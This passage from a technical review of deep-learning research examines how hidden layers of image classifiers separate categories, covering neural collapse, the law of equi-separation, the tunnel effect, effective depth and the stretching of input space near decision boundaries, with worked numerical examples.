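The number of categories, C, limits the angle that can separate every pair of category means. If the arrows from the overall mean to the category means are scaled to length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(C − 1). The widest possible angle is therefore 180° for two categories, 120° for three, and about 96° for ten.

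In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) study a three-layer network whose first two layers are very wide. They prove that if the loss is small and its gradient is close to zero, the variation within categories in the last hidden layer must also be close to zero. Training on the squared error between outputs and correct answers leads to this combination of small loss and near-zero gradient. Their result does not cover earlier hidden layers.

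In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured collapse in every hidden layer of an MLP with six layers of 4,096 units and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, trained on five image data sets. In most cases, the variation within categories fell steadily over the first layers and then hardly changed. The angles between category means kept widening towards the ideal through the whole network. Agreement between the nearest-mean rule and the network's output also rose, but it levelled off later than the variation within categories because the widening angles continued to improve it. Agreement was complete in the earlier layers on MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but only in the last layers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

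Most of the shrinkage may seem to come early partly because a linear scale hides proportional drops in later layers. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues also found, in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (2023), that variation within categories decreases from layer to layer relative to variation between them.

*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) repeated part of the work of Parker and colleagues with an MLP of the same size, ten random starting points and four data sets. Once training began, variation within categories was smaller in later layers. In the sixth layer, separation fuzziness divided by the number of categories fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end on CIFAR-10, and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 decrease contradicts one result of Parker and colleagues, whose CIFAR-100 networks showed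 no significant decrease during training. The reason for the difference is unclear, because both groups used squared error, the same optimizer and the same penalty on large weights.

Both groups measured only training items. This may explain much of the difference between their results and those of Schilling and colleagues, who found CIFAR-10 test images poorly separated even in layer 15. Parker and colleagues list measuring test data as the next step.

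Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that, at the end of training, an average of 24% of the sixth layer's units on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100 were silent for a given category, meaning that they output zero for every item in it. Most of these units were active for other categories. Such a unit adds no variation within the categories for which it is silent, and it helps separate them from the categories that activate it. Collapse does not require silent units, however. Parker and colleagues found largely the same pattern with tanh and LeakyReLU, activation functions that do not turn all negative sums into zeros.

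Another measure moved in the opposite direction. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto randomly split the items of each category into two halves and compared the correlations between the layer's units in each half. In the last layer, the two halves differed more after training than before it, even when the researchers excluded units that were silent for many categories. Items can thus move very close together while the pattern of their remaining variation becomes less consistent. This may be partly because correlation ignores the size of a variation, so tiny differences between items count as much as large ones.

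### Separation in the last layers

In three studies of convolutional networks, the improvement came much later. *Hidden Classification Layers* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2023) computed the GDV in LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, in a network with three convolutional layers, and in ResNet18. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the GDV improved only slightly or wavered over the first layers, then improved sharply in the last ones. The paper connects this to earlier evidence that the gradients of the loss in a network's first layers behave much like a random walk, which would make those layers hard to train. The results of Masarczyk and colleagues do not fit this explanation well, since the early layers of their VGG-19 changed the most during training.

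In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) found an even sharper change in ResNet152, which has 152 layers. They took 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 categories and found the 30 nearest neighbours of each one in every layer. At layer 142, only 10% of the neighbours belonged to the same category as the photograph, but by the end of the network about 72% did. Five other networks showed a similar late jump.

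The 10% figure understates how much the earlier layers had already grouped the images. With 300 equally large categories, random neighbours would match only 0.3% of the time. Doimo and colleagues also found that images first gathered in broad groups of related categories, and formed a separate cluster for each category only near the output. A score that counts only exact category matches misses the broad groups. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* places the transition in the same layers, but it presents the same analysis of ResNet152, so it is not an independent replication.

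Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured entanglement in the last block of a ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. Entanglement is low when an item's close neighbours mostly share its category. It first fell in every layer, then rose again in every layer except the last. The researchers suggest that the earlier layers were learning features that several categories share.

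The type of network explains part of the difference between these results and those from MLPs. A convolutional layer has separate units for the same feature at different places in the image, so a cat on the left and a cat on the right may activate different units and end up far apart. A fully connected layer can combine features from different places. Schilling and colleagues tested ResNet50 on photographs from categories it had not learned. The GDV had no rapid phase but dropped sharply in the fully connected layer near the end, which they attribute to this layer combining features across the image. Convolution does not always delay separation, though. Their 15-layer convolutional network, trained on MNIST without pooling layers (which merge neighbouring positions), produced a three-phase curve like those of the MLPs.

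Separation also happens in later layers when the task is harder. In Schilling's MLPs, it began to improve immediately on MNIST but only after five layers on CIFAR-10. Masarczyk and colleagues found that linear probes on ResNet34 reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 29 on CIFAR-100. In VGG-19, switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 moved this point only from layer 7 to layer 8, so the effect of difficulty depends on the design of the network.

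Whether a change in separation looks early or late depends on how many layers the network has. LeNet-5 has only seven, including its pooling layers. If its GDV drops in the last two, the drop starts after about as many layers as the rapid phase in a 15-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, but the drop looks late in LeNet-5 while the rapid phase looks early in the MLP.

Apicella and colleagues found that categories become compact late in the network, while Masarczyk and colleagues found that they become linearly readable early. These results do not conflict, because compactness and linear readability are different measures of separation.

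### What layer position can and cannot explain

The comparisons with untrained networks are good evidence that training causes most of the increase in the categoricality index. The increase also appears in several kinds of network and remains when dropout is removed. But the layers' scores are not independent, because each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer. Scores from 15 layers of one network are therefore much weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments, and repeated runs from different random starts matter more than the number of layers.

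Two experiments that directly changed the separation in hidden layers give conflicting evidence on whether better separation makes a network more accurate. In one, Apicella and colleagues attached an extra linear classifier to each hidden layer and added its error to the training loss, which pushed every layer to separate the categories. The GDV improved in almost all cases, and test accuracy rose in all of them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 71.5% in LeNet-5 and from 86.3% to 89.0% in ResNet18.

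Frosst and colleagues instead rewarded their networks for keeping the categories entangled in the hidden layers. Test accuracy also improved, though by less. On CIFAR-10, the average over 100 runs rose from 89.7% to 89.9%, and on MNIST the average over four runs rose from 98.8% to 99.2%.

The two results are compatible because the interventions acted on different properties. An extra linear classifier requires only some direction that separates the categories, while entanglement depends on which items are close neighbours. A layer can have such a direction even if the nearest neighbours of most items belong to other categories and share, for example, a colour or a pose. Both interventions may also have helped by reducing overfitting, which is how Frosst and colleagues explain theirs. Either way, a layer that separates its categories more tightly does not necessarily contribute more to accuracy.

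Researchers also cannot tell from a single network why later layers separate categories better. Separation might improve because the input has passed through more transformations, or because the layer is closer to the output, where the training loss is applied. In a network with L layers, layer ℓ is always L − ℓ steps from the output, so both explanations predict the same curve. Researchers can distinguish them only by comparing networks with different numbers of layers.

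## Networks of different depths compared

Comparing networks of different depths can show whether later layers separate categories better because the input has passed through more layers or because they are closer to the output. If the number of layers passed through matters, layer 4 should separate the categories equally well in a 5-layer and a 15-layer MLP. If closeness to the output matters, layer 4 of the 5-layer network should separate them about as well as layer 14 of the 15-layer one. The two best-known experiments gave conflicting results.

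### One curve for every depth

Schilling and colleagues trained MLPs with 3, 7, 11 and 15 hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and computed the GDV in every layer. All four curves followed the same course, which they call the "master curve". Layer 3 had about the same score whether it was the last hidden layer or had twelve more after it. They had reasoned that the networks might develop different representations, because backpropagation starts at the output, which is much closer to layer 3 in a short network than in a long one.

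On CIFAR-10 the rapid phase of the curve runs from about layer 5 to layer 10. A network with 3 hidden layers therefore ends before the rapid phase starts, one with 7 ends early in it, and one with 11 ends just after it. More layers give better separation in the last hidden layer only because a deeper network gets further along the curve. Schilling and colleagues suggest that each data set has one best sequence of transformations, and that the number of layers limits how much of it a network can carry out. They do not explain why networks of different depths find the same sequence.

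The GDV of the training images also followed a common curve. However, the evidence comes from one data set, which is difficult for an MLP. The GDV of the test images improves by only about 0.07 over the whole curve, so small differences between networks would be hard to see. The paper gives no statistic for how closely the curves agree.

### A constant factor per layer

He and Su reached a different result with separation fuzziness, which compares the variation within categories to the variation between them. They trained feedforward networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, using three training algorithms. In all nine networks, the logarithm of the fuzziness fell along an almost straight line from layer to layer, with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that every layer multiplies the fuzziness by the same factor, ρ:

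D_ℓ = ρ^ℓ · D₀

Here D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw images and D_ℓ is the fuzziness after ℓ layers. He and Su call this the law of equi-separation. In the 20-layer network trained with the Adam algorithm, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness. At that rate, fuzziness halves every ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) = 3.45 layers.

The law describes the later part of training. Before training, fuzziness may increase from layer to layer. The layers near the input then improve first, and the later layers catch up. In a 20-layer network, the straight line appeared around epoch 100 of 600 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), but the fuzziness of the last hidden layer did not settle until after epoch 400.

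Two further experiments suggest that the layers make equal progress because they are trained together. He and Su trained the first ten layers of a 20-layer network with the rest frozen, then the last ten with the first ten frozen. The line became less straight, with a correlation of −0.971 instead of −0.997. But when they kept ten layers of a trained network fixed and trained five new ones on top, the law appeared among the new layers.

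Adding layers does not always reduce the final fuzziness, because the factor ρ can move closer to 1 as a network gets deeper. Each layer then reduces fuzziness by a smaller proportion. He and Su found the lowest final fuzziness with 6 layers on MNIST, 10 on Fashion-MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer networks. He and Su think this is because 8 layers are enough for this data set and additional ones only make training harder.

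Some theory also supports a constant factor that varies with network depth. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive one in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* for networks without nonlinear activation functions, where it depends on the number of layers and their width.

### The conflict in numbers

He and Su count the output layer, so their 20-layer network has 19 hidden layers. If each multiplies the fuzziness by 0.818, then 0.818¹⁹ = 2.2% of the initial fuzziness remains after the last one. An 8-layer network has 7 hidden layers and would need a factor of 0.58 per layer to reach the same level. The table's values for both networks are calculated, not measured, and assume that each network follows the law exactly.

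| Layer position | Fuzziness left, 20-layer network (ρ = 0.818) | Fuzziness left, 8-layer network (ρ = 0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw images) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 58% |
| 4 | 45% | 11% |
| 7 | 25% | 2.2% |
| 11 | 11% | – |
| 19 | 2.2% | – |

After layer 4, the short network has 11% of its fuzziness left and the long one has 45%. The long network takes 11 layers to get down to 11%. If fuzziness followed the same curve in both networks, their values would match through layer 7, where the short network ends, and it would still have 25% left.

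The conflict is larger than the illustration suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, the 8-layer networks ended with less fuzziness than the 20-layer ones, so their factor must have been below 0.58 if they started from the same images. This final ranking alone rules out a master curve for fuzziness in these networks, because on a shared curve that falls at every layer, the deeper network would always end lower.

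### What might reconcile the findings

The choice between training and test images does not explain the conflict. He and Su measured training images and found that the law held only roughly on test images, but Schilling and colleagues' curves also coincided for training images.

The difference between the two scores explains less than one might expect. In a wide layer with ten equally large categories, one can estimate the GDV from the ratio of within-category to between-category variance, assuming that this ratio is the same for every unit and that the units vary independently. A ratio of 12 gives a GDV of about −0.03, roughly the starting value on CIFAR-10, and a ratio of 3 gives about −0.10, roughly the value after the rapid phase. A fourfold gap in the ratio at layer 4, as in the table, would therefore change the GDV by about as much as the whole improvement along the master curve, and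 Schilling and colleagues would very probably have noticed it.

The GDV gives every unit equal weight, while fuzziness measures only the scatter along the directions in which the category means differ. Two networks could therefore reduce the scatter along those directions at different rates and still have similar GDV curves, because most of the scatter lies in other directions. This is only a possibility, because neither study computed both scores on the same networks.

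Training length may matter more. In He and Su's networks, the layers near the input learned first. If training stops early, a network could therefore separate the categories mostly in those layers, which would resemble a GDV curve that improves and then levels off. Schilling and colleagues do not report how long they trained their networks.

The networks also learned their tasks to different degrees. By default, He and Su trained on only 1,000 images, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, and for CIFAR-10 they kept one of the three colour channels. A 20-layer network classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 23.85% of the test images, where guessing would give 10%. In this case the law describes how a network separates images it has largely memorized. The law also appeared on Fashion-MNIST with samples of 2,000 and 5,000 images and with 32 × 32 pixel images, though larger samples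 could make fuzziness halve more slowly. Schilling and colleagues used full-size images, and even in layer 15 the test images remained poorly separated.

For each training algorithm, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates (the size of the weight adjustments) and kept the network that fitted the law best. Their near-perfect correlations therefore show that networks can follow the law, but not how often they do. The law also depended on batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's sums across a small group of training examples. Without it, the networks were hard to train, and even those that trained well often did not follow the law clearly. Schilling and colleagues do not mention using batch normalization. However, three other researchers reproduced He and Su's results, so the law is not limited to one set of runs.

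The two studies agree more closely on how many layers are useful. Schilling and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that the best depth is reached at the last layer of the rapid phase. The table compares this depth with He and Su's best depths, not counting output layers.

| Data set | Hidden layers to the end of the rapid GDV phase | Hidden layers in the network with the lowest final fuzziness |
|---|---|---|
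| MNIST | 5 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 |

The order is the same and the numbers are close, which is surprising given how differently the two groups trained their networks. The numbers mean different things, though. Adding layers past the end of the rapid phase does no harm, since the GDV levels off or keeps improving slowly, but adding them past He and Su's best depth makes the final fuzziness worse.

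### Minimal effective depth

Galanti and colleagues trained networks in nearly the same way as He and Su, with batch normalization, ReLU units and the same penalty on large weights, but scored each layer by its nearest-mean accuracy. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer in which the nearest-mean rule misclassifies at most a share ε of the training images. If no layer does, the effective depth is the full number of layers.

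One hypothesis is that every data set has a threshold depth, L₀. Any network of a given type with at least L₀ layers, trained by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, should separate the categories by the nearest-mean rule from about layer L₀ onwards. Making the network deeper would add layers after this point without moving it.

In their main experiment, Galanti and colleagues used convolutional networks with 400 channels per layer on CIFAR-10. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-mean rule classified almost all training images correctly from the eighth layer on. They give the effective depth of these networks as 7, because their effective depths are one lower than their layer numbers. They also measured effective depth on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for a range of values of ε, averaging over five random starting points, and found that it hardly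 changed with the number of layers. MLPs with 300 units per layer on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Fashion-MNIST behaved similarly once they were deep enough.

These results are hard to reconcile with the law of equi-separation. If nearest-mean accuracy depended directly on fuzziness, the first layer to separate the categories should come much later in a deep network than in a shallow one. In the illustration, for example, layer 11 of the 20-layer network matches layer 4 of the 8-layer network. Because the training recipes were so similar, batch normalization alone cannot explain the difference. More likely causes are He and Su's small samples, their selection of runs, and the choice of score.

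Galanti and colleagues' results do not fully support a master curve either. The nearest-mean accuracy of a given layer changed as they added layers to the network, and approached a fixed value only as the network became deep. Neural collapse was also stronger in deeper networks, on both training and test images. A common curve may therefore be a limit that deep networks approach, and it may hold for accuracy but not for compactness. Once a layer classifies all the training images correctly, its nearest-mean accuracy on them cannot improve, even if its categories keep shrinking.

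Effective depth changes with the task. Galanti and colleagues gave some training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. In a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ε at 2%, effective depth rose from 5 with correct labels to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. The effect was larger in a narrower 10-layer network on MNIST, where, with ε at 1%, effective depth rose from 5 with correct labels to 10 when 2% of the labels were random. The last hidden layer separated the training categories perfectly in both cases, so measuring separation only there would have missed the difference.

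This is a reason to be cautious about He and Su's networks. Memorizing seems to take more layers than learning a pattern that also holds for new images. A network that mostly memorizes may therefore use all its layers to separate the categories, which could make separation improve steadily up to the last layer. Neither group tested this explanation.

Galanti and colleagues also use effective depth to estimate the error on new images. They guess an error rate p, give random labels to that share of a second set of images, and check how many layers a network needs to fit both sets together. If it needs more layers than the effective depth of a network trained on the first set alone, the error on new images is probably not much above p. The estimates were loose, at 10% on MNIST, where the true error was 0.75%, and 20% on Fashion-MNIST, where it was 9.96%. But the older formulas they used for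 comparison gave values in the thousands or higher, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The method also assumes that a network's mistakes fall evenly across images and categories.

In the same experiment, the extra layers had little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, networks with 10, 12 and 15 layers had test errors of 0.75%, 0.74% and 0.74%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error was 9.96% at all three depths. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 26.59% with 16 layers to 26.48% with 20.

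### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear probes. They trained MLPs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, without a penalty on large weights. In all four networks, probe accuracy came close to the network's final accuracy at about layer 4 or 5. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the layers after it the tunnel. In these MLPs, adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. They conclude that networks use a fixed capacity for a given task, whatever their total size.

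The numerical rank of the representations supports the same conclusion, since it followed a similar course in all four MLPs. Masarczyk and colleagues define this rank as the number of singular values of the covariance matrix of a layer's activations that exceed a thousandth of the largest one. In the convolutional network VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 weight updates, long before the network had finished learning.

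Long training alone therefore does not produce steady progress through all the layers. These MLPs trained for more epochs than He and Su's, on 50 times as many images, but linear separability still levelled off after a few layers. However, probe accuracy, like nearest-mean accuracy, does not measure how much more compact the categories become in the tunnel.

Whether the fixed point exists in other kinds of network depends on their design. The table gives the layer at which a probe reached 95% of final accuracy on CIFAR-10, for networks with 0.25, 1 and 2 times the usual number of channels.

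| Network | Quarter width | Usual width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

The two VGG networks, which stack their layers in a simple sequence as an MLP does, reached the threshold at the same layer at every width. ResNets have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, and at the usual width the longer ResNet reached the threshold seven layers later than the shorter one. This may be because each block in a ResNet changes the representation less, so a longer network can spread the same total change over more layers.

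If the tunnel adds little accuracy, a network without one should do almost as well. Masarczyk and colleagues trained versions of VGG-19 with fewer convolutional layers from scratch, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full network until the network became shorter than the extractor. In *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026) removed the tunnel during training. After each epoch, they computed the ratio of within-category to between-category variance in every layer and compared it with its value after the first epoch. The ratio tended to rise in early layers and fall in later ones. Once this pattern had held for 15 epochs, they cut off the later layers, attached a single output layer and continued training. The shortened MLPs, VGGs and ResNets had far fewer weights than the full networks and about the same accuracy.

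### What extra layers do to new categories

Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained linear probes on each layer to recognize ten CIFAR-100 categories that the networks had not learned. In most networks, accuracy on these new categories peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell through the tunnel along with the rank. This is plausible, because a layer that keeps only about ten directions of variation has discarded much of what could distinguish other categories.

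When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-100, those that had learned fewer categories had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 started to fall in an earlier layer. Accuracy fell least on STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR-10.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the effect is. They trained 64 VGG networks, ResNets and vision transformers under different conditions and used 8,604 probes to measure accuracy on the original categories and on eight other data sets. Their main score is the last hidden layer's accuracy on a new data set as a percentage of the best layer's accuracy, so 100% means there is no tunnel. Averaged over the eight data sets, 39 of the 64 networks scored below 80%, which they call a strong tunnel,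 and 4 had practically no tunnel.

The training data made the largest difference. With the total held at 10,000 images, dividing them among more categories greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images to a fixed set of 100 categories had a much smaller effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average score from 64% to 78%. Larger images also helped. Among eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, only the two versions of ResNet50 had a tunnel, and it was weak, whereas networks trained on CIFAR always had one.

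Harun and colleagues also showed that the two signs of a tunnel can appear in different layers. In a 17-layer VGG-type network trained on 32 × 32 pixel images, the probe for the original categories reached 95% of final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new data sets began to fall at layer 9. Defining the tunnel by accuracy on the original task, as Masarczyk and colleagues do, would miss five of its layers.

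The two groups disagree about what the later layers, or tunnel, learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 categories and then on the other five. When they combined the extractor from the first task with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first task was 92.5%, compared with 92.0% with the original tunnel. They concluded that the tunnel's compression does not depend on the task. Harun and colleagues repeated the approach with ResNet18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet categories, and accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones. The tunnel in these networks had therefore learned something specific to its task. The different data and architecture may explain the disagreement. Masarczyk and colleagues' own experiments also suggest a limit to their conclusion, since a tunnel trained on fewer categories performed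 poorly on a task with more.

Harun and colleagues therefore revise the hypothesis. They propose that the extractor gets longer as the training images become more diverse, and that with enough diversity it takes up the whole network, leaving no tunnel. This fits one result of Schilling and colleagues, who found that the GDV began to improve in a later layer on harder data sets. The revised hypothesis also implies that results from small images in ten categories, which nearly all the MLP experiments use, probably exaggerate how many layers a network leaves unused.

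Harun and colleagues tested the effect of depth by comparing 11-layer and 17-layer versions of their VGG-type network in 48 matched pairs of experiments. The 11-layer version retained 89% of its best accuracy on new data sets, compared with 69% for the 17-layer version. Extra layers that barely change accuracy on the original categories can therefore make the last hidden layer much less useful for other categories. The study included no MLPs, so it doesn't show whether more diverse training images would also shorten the tunnel in MLPs.

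## Stretching of space near category boundaries

Each score in the previous sections is a single number for how well a layer separates the categories, so it doesn't show which parts of the input space the layer stretches or compresses. To find that out, researchers measure how far a representation moves when the input changes slightly. In a trained classifier, a small change near the boundary between two categories usually moves the representation farther than an equal change well inside one category. This unequal stretching is called local warping, and it is the network counterpart of categorical perception in human listeners.

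### Two ways to measure local warping

One way to measure stretching comes from experiments on speech sounds. Researchers build a morphed continuum, a series of inputs that changes in small steps from an item of one category to an item of another. They record a layer's activations for each input and compute the neural distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the activations for neighboring inputs. The layer stretches the input space where these distances are large and compresses it where they are small.

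The other method needs no continuum, because it uses derivatives. The Jacobian J of a layer is a table with one row per unit and one column per input value. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the activation of unit i changes with input value j. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the representation moves by about Jδ. The squared distance it covers is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ g δ, with g = JᵀJ.

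The matrix g is the metric that the layer induces on the input space. It converts small steps in the input into distances in the layer. Its volume element, √det g, is the factor by which the layer scales the volume of a tiny patch of the input space.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units. At a given input point, the first unit changes at a rate of 3 with the first input, the second unit changes at a rate of 0.5 with the second input, and neither unit changes with the other input. A step of 0.01 in the first input then moves the representation by 0.03, and the same step in the second input moves it by 0.005. The metric g has 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so √det g = √2.25 = 1.5, and the layer multiplies the area of a tiny square at that point by 1.5.

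The volume element combines the stretching in all directions into one number. If the second rate were 0.1 instead of 0.5, √det g would be 0.3, so the layer would shrink the square even though it still tripled every step along the first input. This matters at a category boundary, where a layer may well stretch steps across the boundary and compress steps along it.

The two methods also use different scales. For small angles, the cosine distance is about half the squared angle, so a ninefold peak in neural distance means only a threefold stretch. Neural distances also depend on the number of images in the continuum. With 49 steps instead of 15, each step is about a third as long and the neural distances are about a tenth as large, so the shapes of the two curves can be compared but not their heights.

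The metric of a single layer also indicates where the stretching comes from. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, write it for a layer of n units as

g = (1/n) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where wⱼ holds the weights of unit j, zⱼ is its weighted sum plus bias, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. A sigmoid function is steepest where its input is zero and almost flat where its input is large. Each sigmoid unit therefore stretches the space along the direction of its own weights, mainly near the surface where its sum is zero. A layer stretches the region around a category boundary if training has placed the steep parts of many units there.

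In a 2025 experiment, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal fed an MLP trained on MNIST a continuum of images from a 1 to a 7 and plotted the responses of individual units in the last hidden layer. Many units' responses changed smoothly along the continuum, and most steeply roughly where the network's answer changed from 1 to 7. Some units did not respond at all in this part of the input space.

### How stretching compounds over layers

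A small example shows how a second layer can sharpen the warping of the first. Suppose that the input is a single number x, that one category has negative values and the other positive values, and that each layer has one sigmoid unit:

r₁ = sigmoid(4x)

r₂ = sigmoid(10(r₁ − 0.5)).

The slope of r₁ with respect to x is 4r₁(1 − r₁). It is 1 at the boundary (x = 0) and 0.071 at x = 1, so the first layer stretches the space about 14 times as much at the boundary as at x = 1.

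By the chain rule, dr₂/dx = (dr₂/dr₁)(dr₁/dx), where dr₂/dr₁ = 10r₂(1 − r₂).

| x | Slope of r₁ with respect to x | Slope of r₂ with respect to r₁ | Slope of r₂ with respect to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.0056 |

After two layers, the slope at the boundary is about 446 times the slope at x = 1. The second layer multiplied this ratio by about 31. It stretched the space at the boundary 2.5-fold and compressed it at x = 1 about 13-fold, so most of the increase came from compression inside the category.

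The contrast grows only because the second sigmoid is steepest at r₁ = 0.5, where the first layer puts the boundary. If the second layer were sigmoid(10(r₁ − 0.98)), it would be steepest near x = 1, inside the category. The slope after two layers would then be 0.08 at the boundary and 0.18 at x = 1. Adding layers therefore sharpens the boundary only if training aligns them.

The same rule holds with many inputs if every layer has as many units as there are inputs. The volume element after two layers is then the product of the two layers' volume elements, so their logarithms add. If the layers differ in width, the second factor measures stretching only in the directions that the first layer's representations occupy.

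### Continua between digits

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) began with a similar one-dimensional task, in which two categories had considerably overlapping bell-shaped distributions centred on −0.5 and +0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 sigmoid units to tell the categories apart while random noise multiplied its activations. After training, the neural distance between evenly spaced neighbouring inputs was greatest at the category boundary.

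They checked this result without using neural distance. For each input, they produced 10,000 noisy versions of the hidden layer's activations, then searched for the input whose noise-free activations were closest to each version. Where the layer stretches the space, a given amount of noise corresponds to a small shift in the input, so the inferred inputs should vary little. The inferred inputs varied least near the boundary, as expected.

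A version with two inputs showed that the stretching was greatest across the boundary. During training, the inferred inputs near the boundary came to vary much less across it than along it. The network kept the precision needed to choose a category and lost precision elsewhere. In 2025, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found the same in an MLP with two hidden layers of 32 units trained on three categories. At the boundary between two categories, the last hidden layer stretched space most in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Stretching in the other direction became relatively weaker during training, except where all three categories met.

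Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 gives two superimposed digits, not a digit between them. To create a continuum between images, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained an autoencoder on MNIST. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the code. They encoded two test images, moved in even steps from one code to the other, and decoded each intermediate code into an image. The resulting images look like plausible handwriting that gradually turns from one digit into another.

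They first tested a continuum of 16 images from a 4 to a 9, two digits that networks often confuse, on an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 units. Before training, the neural distance was nearly constant along the continuum in both layers. After the network learned all ten digits, the distance peaked where its answer changed from 4 to 9, and the warping was stronger in the second layer. Since the images were the same before and after training, a sudden change in the images cannot explain the peak.

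Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal repeated the test on a large set of continua, since a single one could be exceptional. They took the first 100 test images of each digit and paired the nth image of one digit with the nth image of another, which gave 4,500 pairs across the 45 combinations of digits. They turned each pair into a continuum of 50 images. They kept a continuum only if the network gave the two digits a combined probability of at least 0.95 at every step, which excluded those that passed through a third digit, and if the boundary was not too close to either end. They fed the remaining 1,650 continua (37%) to an MLP with three hidden layers of 256 units, then aligned the curves at the point where the two digits were equally probable and averaged them.

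Neural distance peaked at the category boundary in all three layers, and the peak was more pronounced in each successive layer. Aligning the curves did not create this peak, because they were aligned by the network's output. Aligning them by the highest neural distance would have produced a peak even from random noise. Averaging may have flattened the peak slightly. A 2025 theory by the same researchers predicts that stretching is often greatest near the boundary but not exactly on it, shifted towards the more variable category.

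The result applies only to digits that border each other directly, such as 4 and 9, because the selection excluded pairs for which the autoencoder's path runs through a third digit. The evidence also concerns only layer position, because all three layers belong to one network.

The 2025 paper also tested whether neural distance is a good approximation of the more exact neural Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a layer's noisy activations are to small changes in the input. Along a 4-to-9 continuum of 31 images, the two curves were almost identical apart from their scale, both in the last hidden layer of an MLP with two hidden layers and in a network with four. The test used noise that was independent across units, which made the exact calculation much easier.

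### A continuum between cats and dogs

Tests on photographs can show whether early layers respond to categories or only to the image. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with six convolutional layers on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, which it classified with about 95% accuracy. They used an image-generating network, trained on different photographs, to build two closed loops of 28 images each, one of close-up faces and one of whole bodies. Each loop led from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog and back to the first dog.

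Two of the four stretches of each loop cross the boundary between cats and dogs, and two stay within a category. A layer that reacted only to visual change should respond to all four, as the first convolutional layers did. Their neural distances mostly followed the pixel differences between neighbouring images and had no clear peak at the boundary. In one loop, the largest jump came where the animal's tongue appeared, which has nothing to do with the difference between cats and dogs.

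In the last hidden layer, only the steps across the boundary produced large distances, and the tongue no longer mattered. The last convolutional layers were in between, still responding to changes within a category but with a clear peak at the boundary. This order agrees with the categoricality index in the same study's convolutional networks.

Unlike the other networks, the MLP on digits had a peak even in its first layer. This may be because the layers of an MLP are fully connected, but the digits are also much simpler images, and these experiments alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

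### Magnified areas along decision boundaries

Continua follow one path through the input space, whereas Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the volume element to map whole areas. They took the idea from Amari and Wu, who in 1999 made support vector machines, a different kind of classifier, more accurate on small tasks by deliberately magnifying the space near the boundary. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested whether neural networks develop such magnification on their own during ordinary training.

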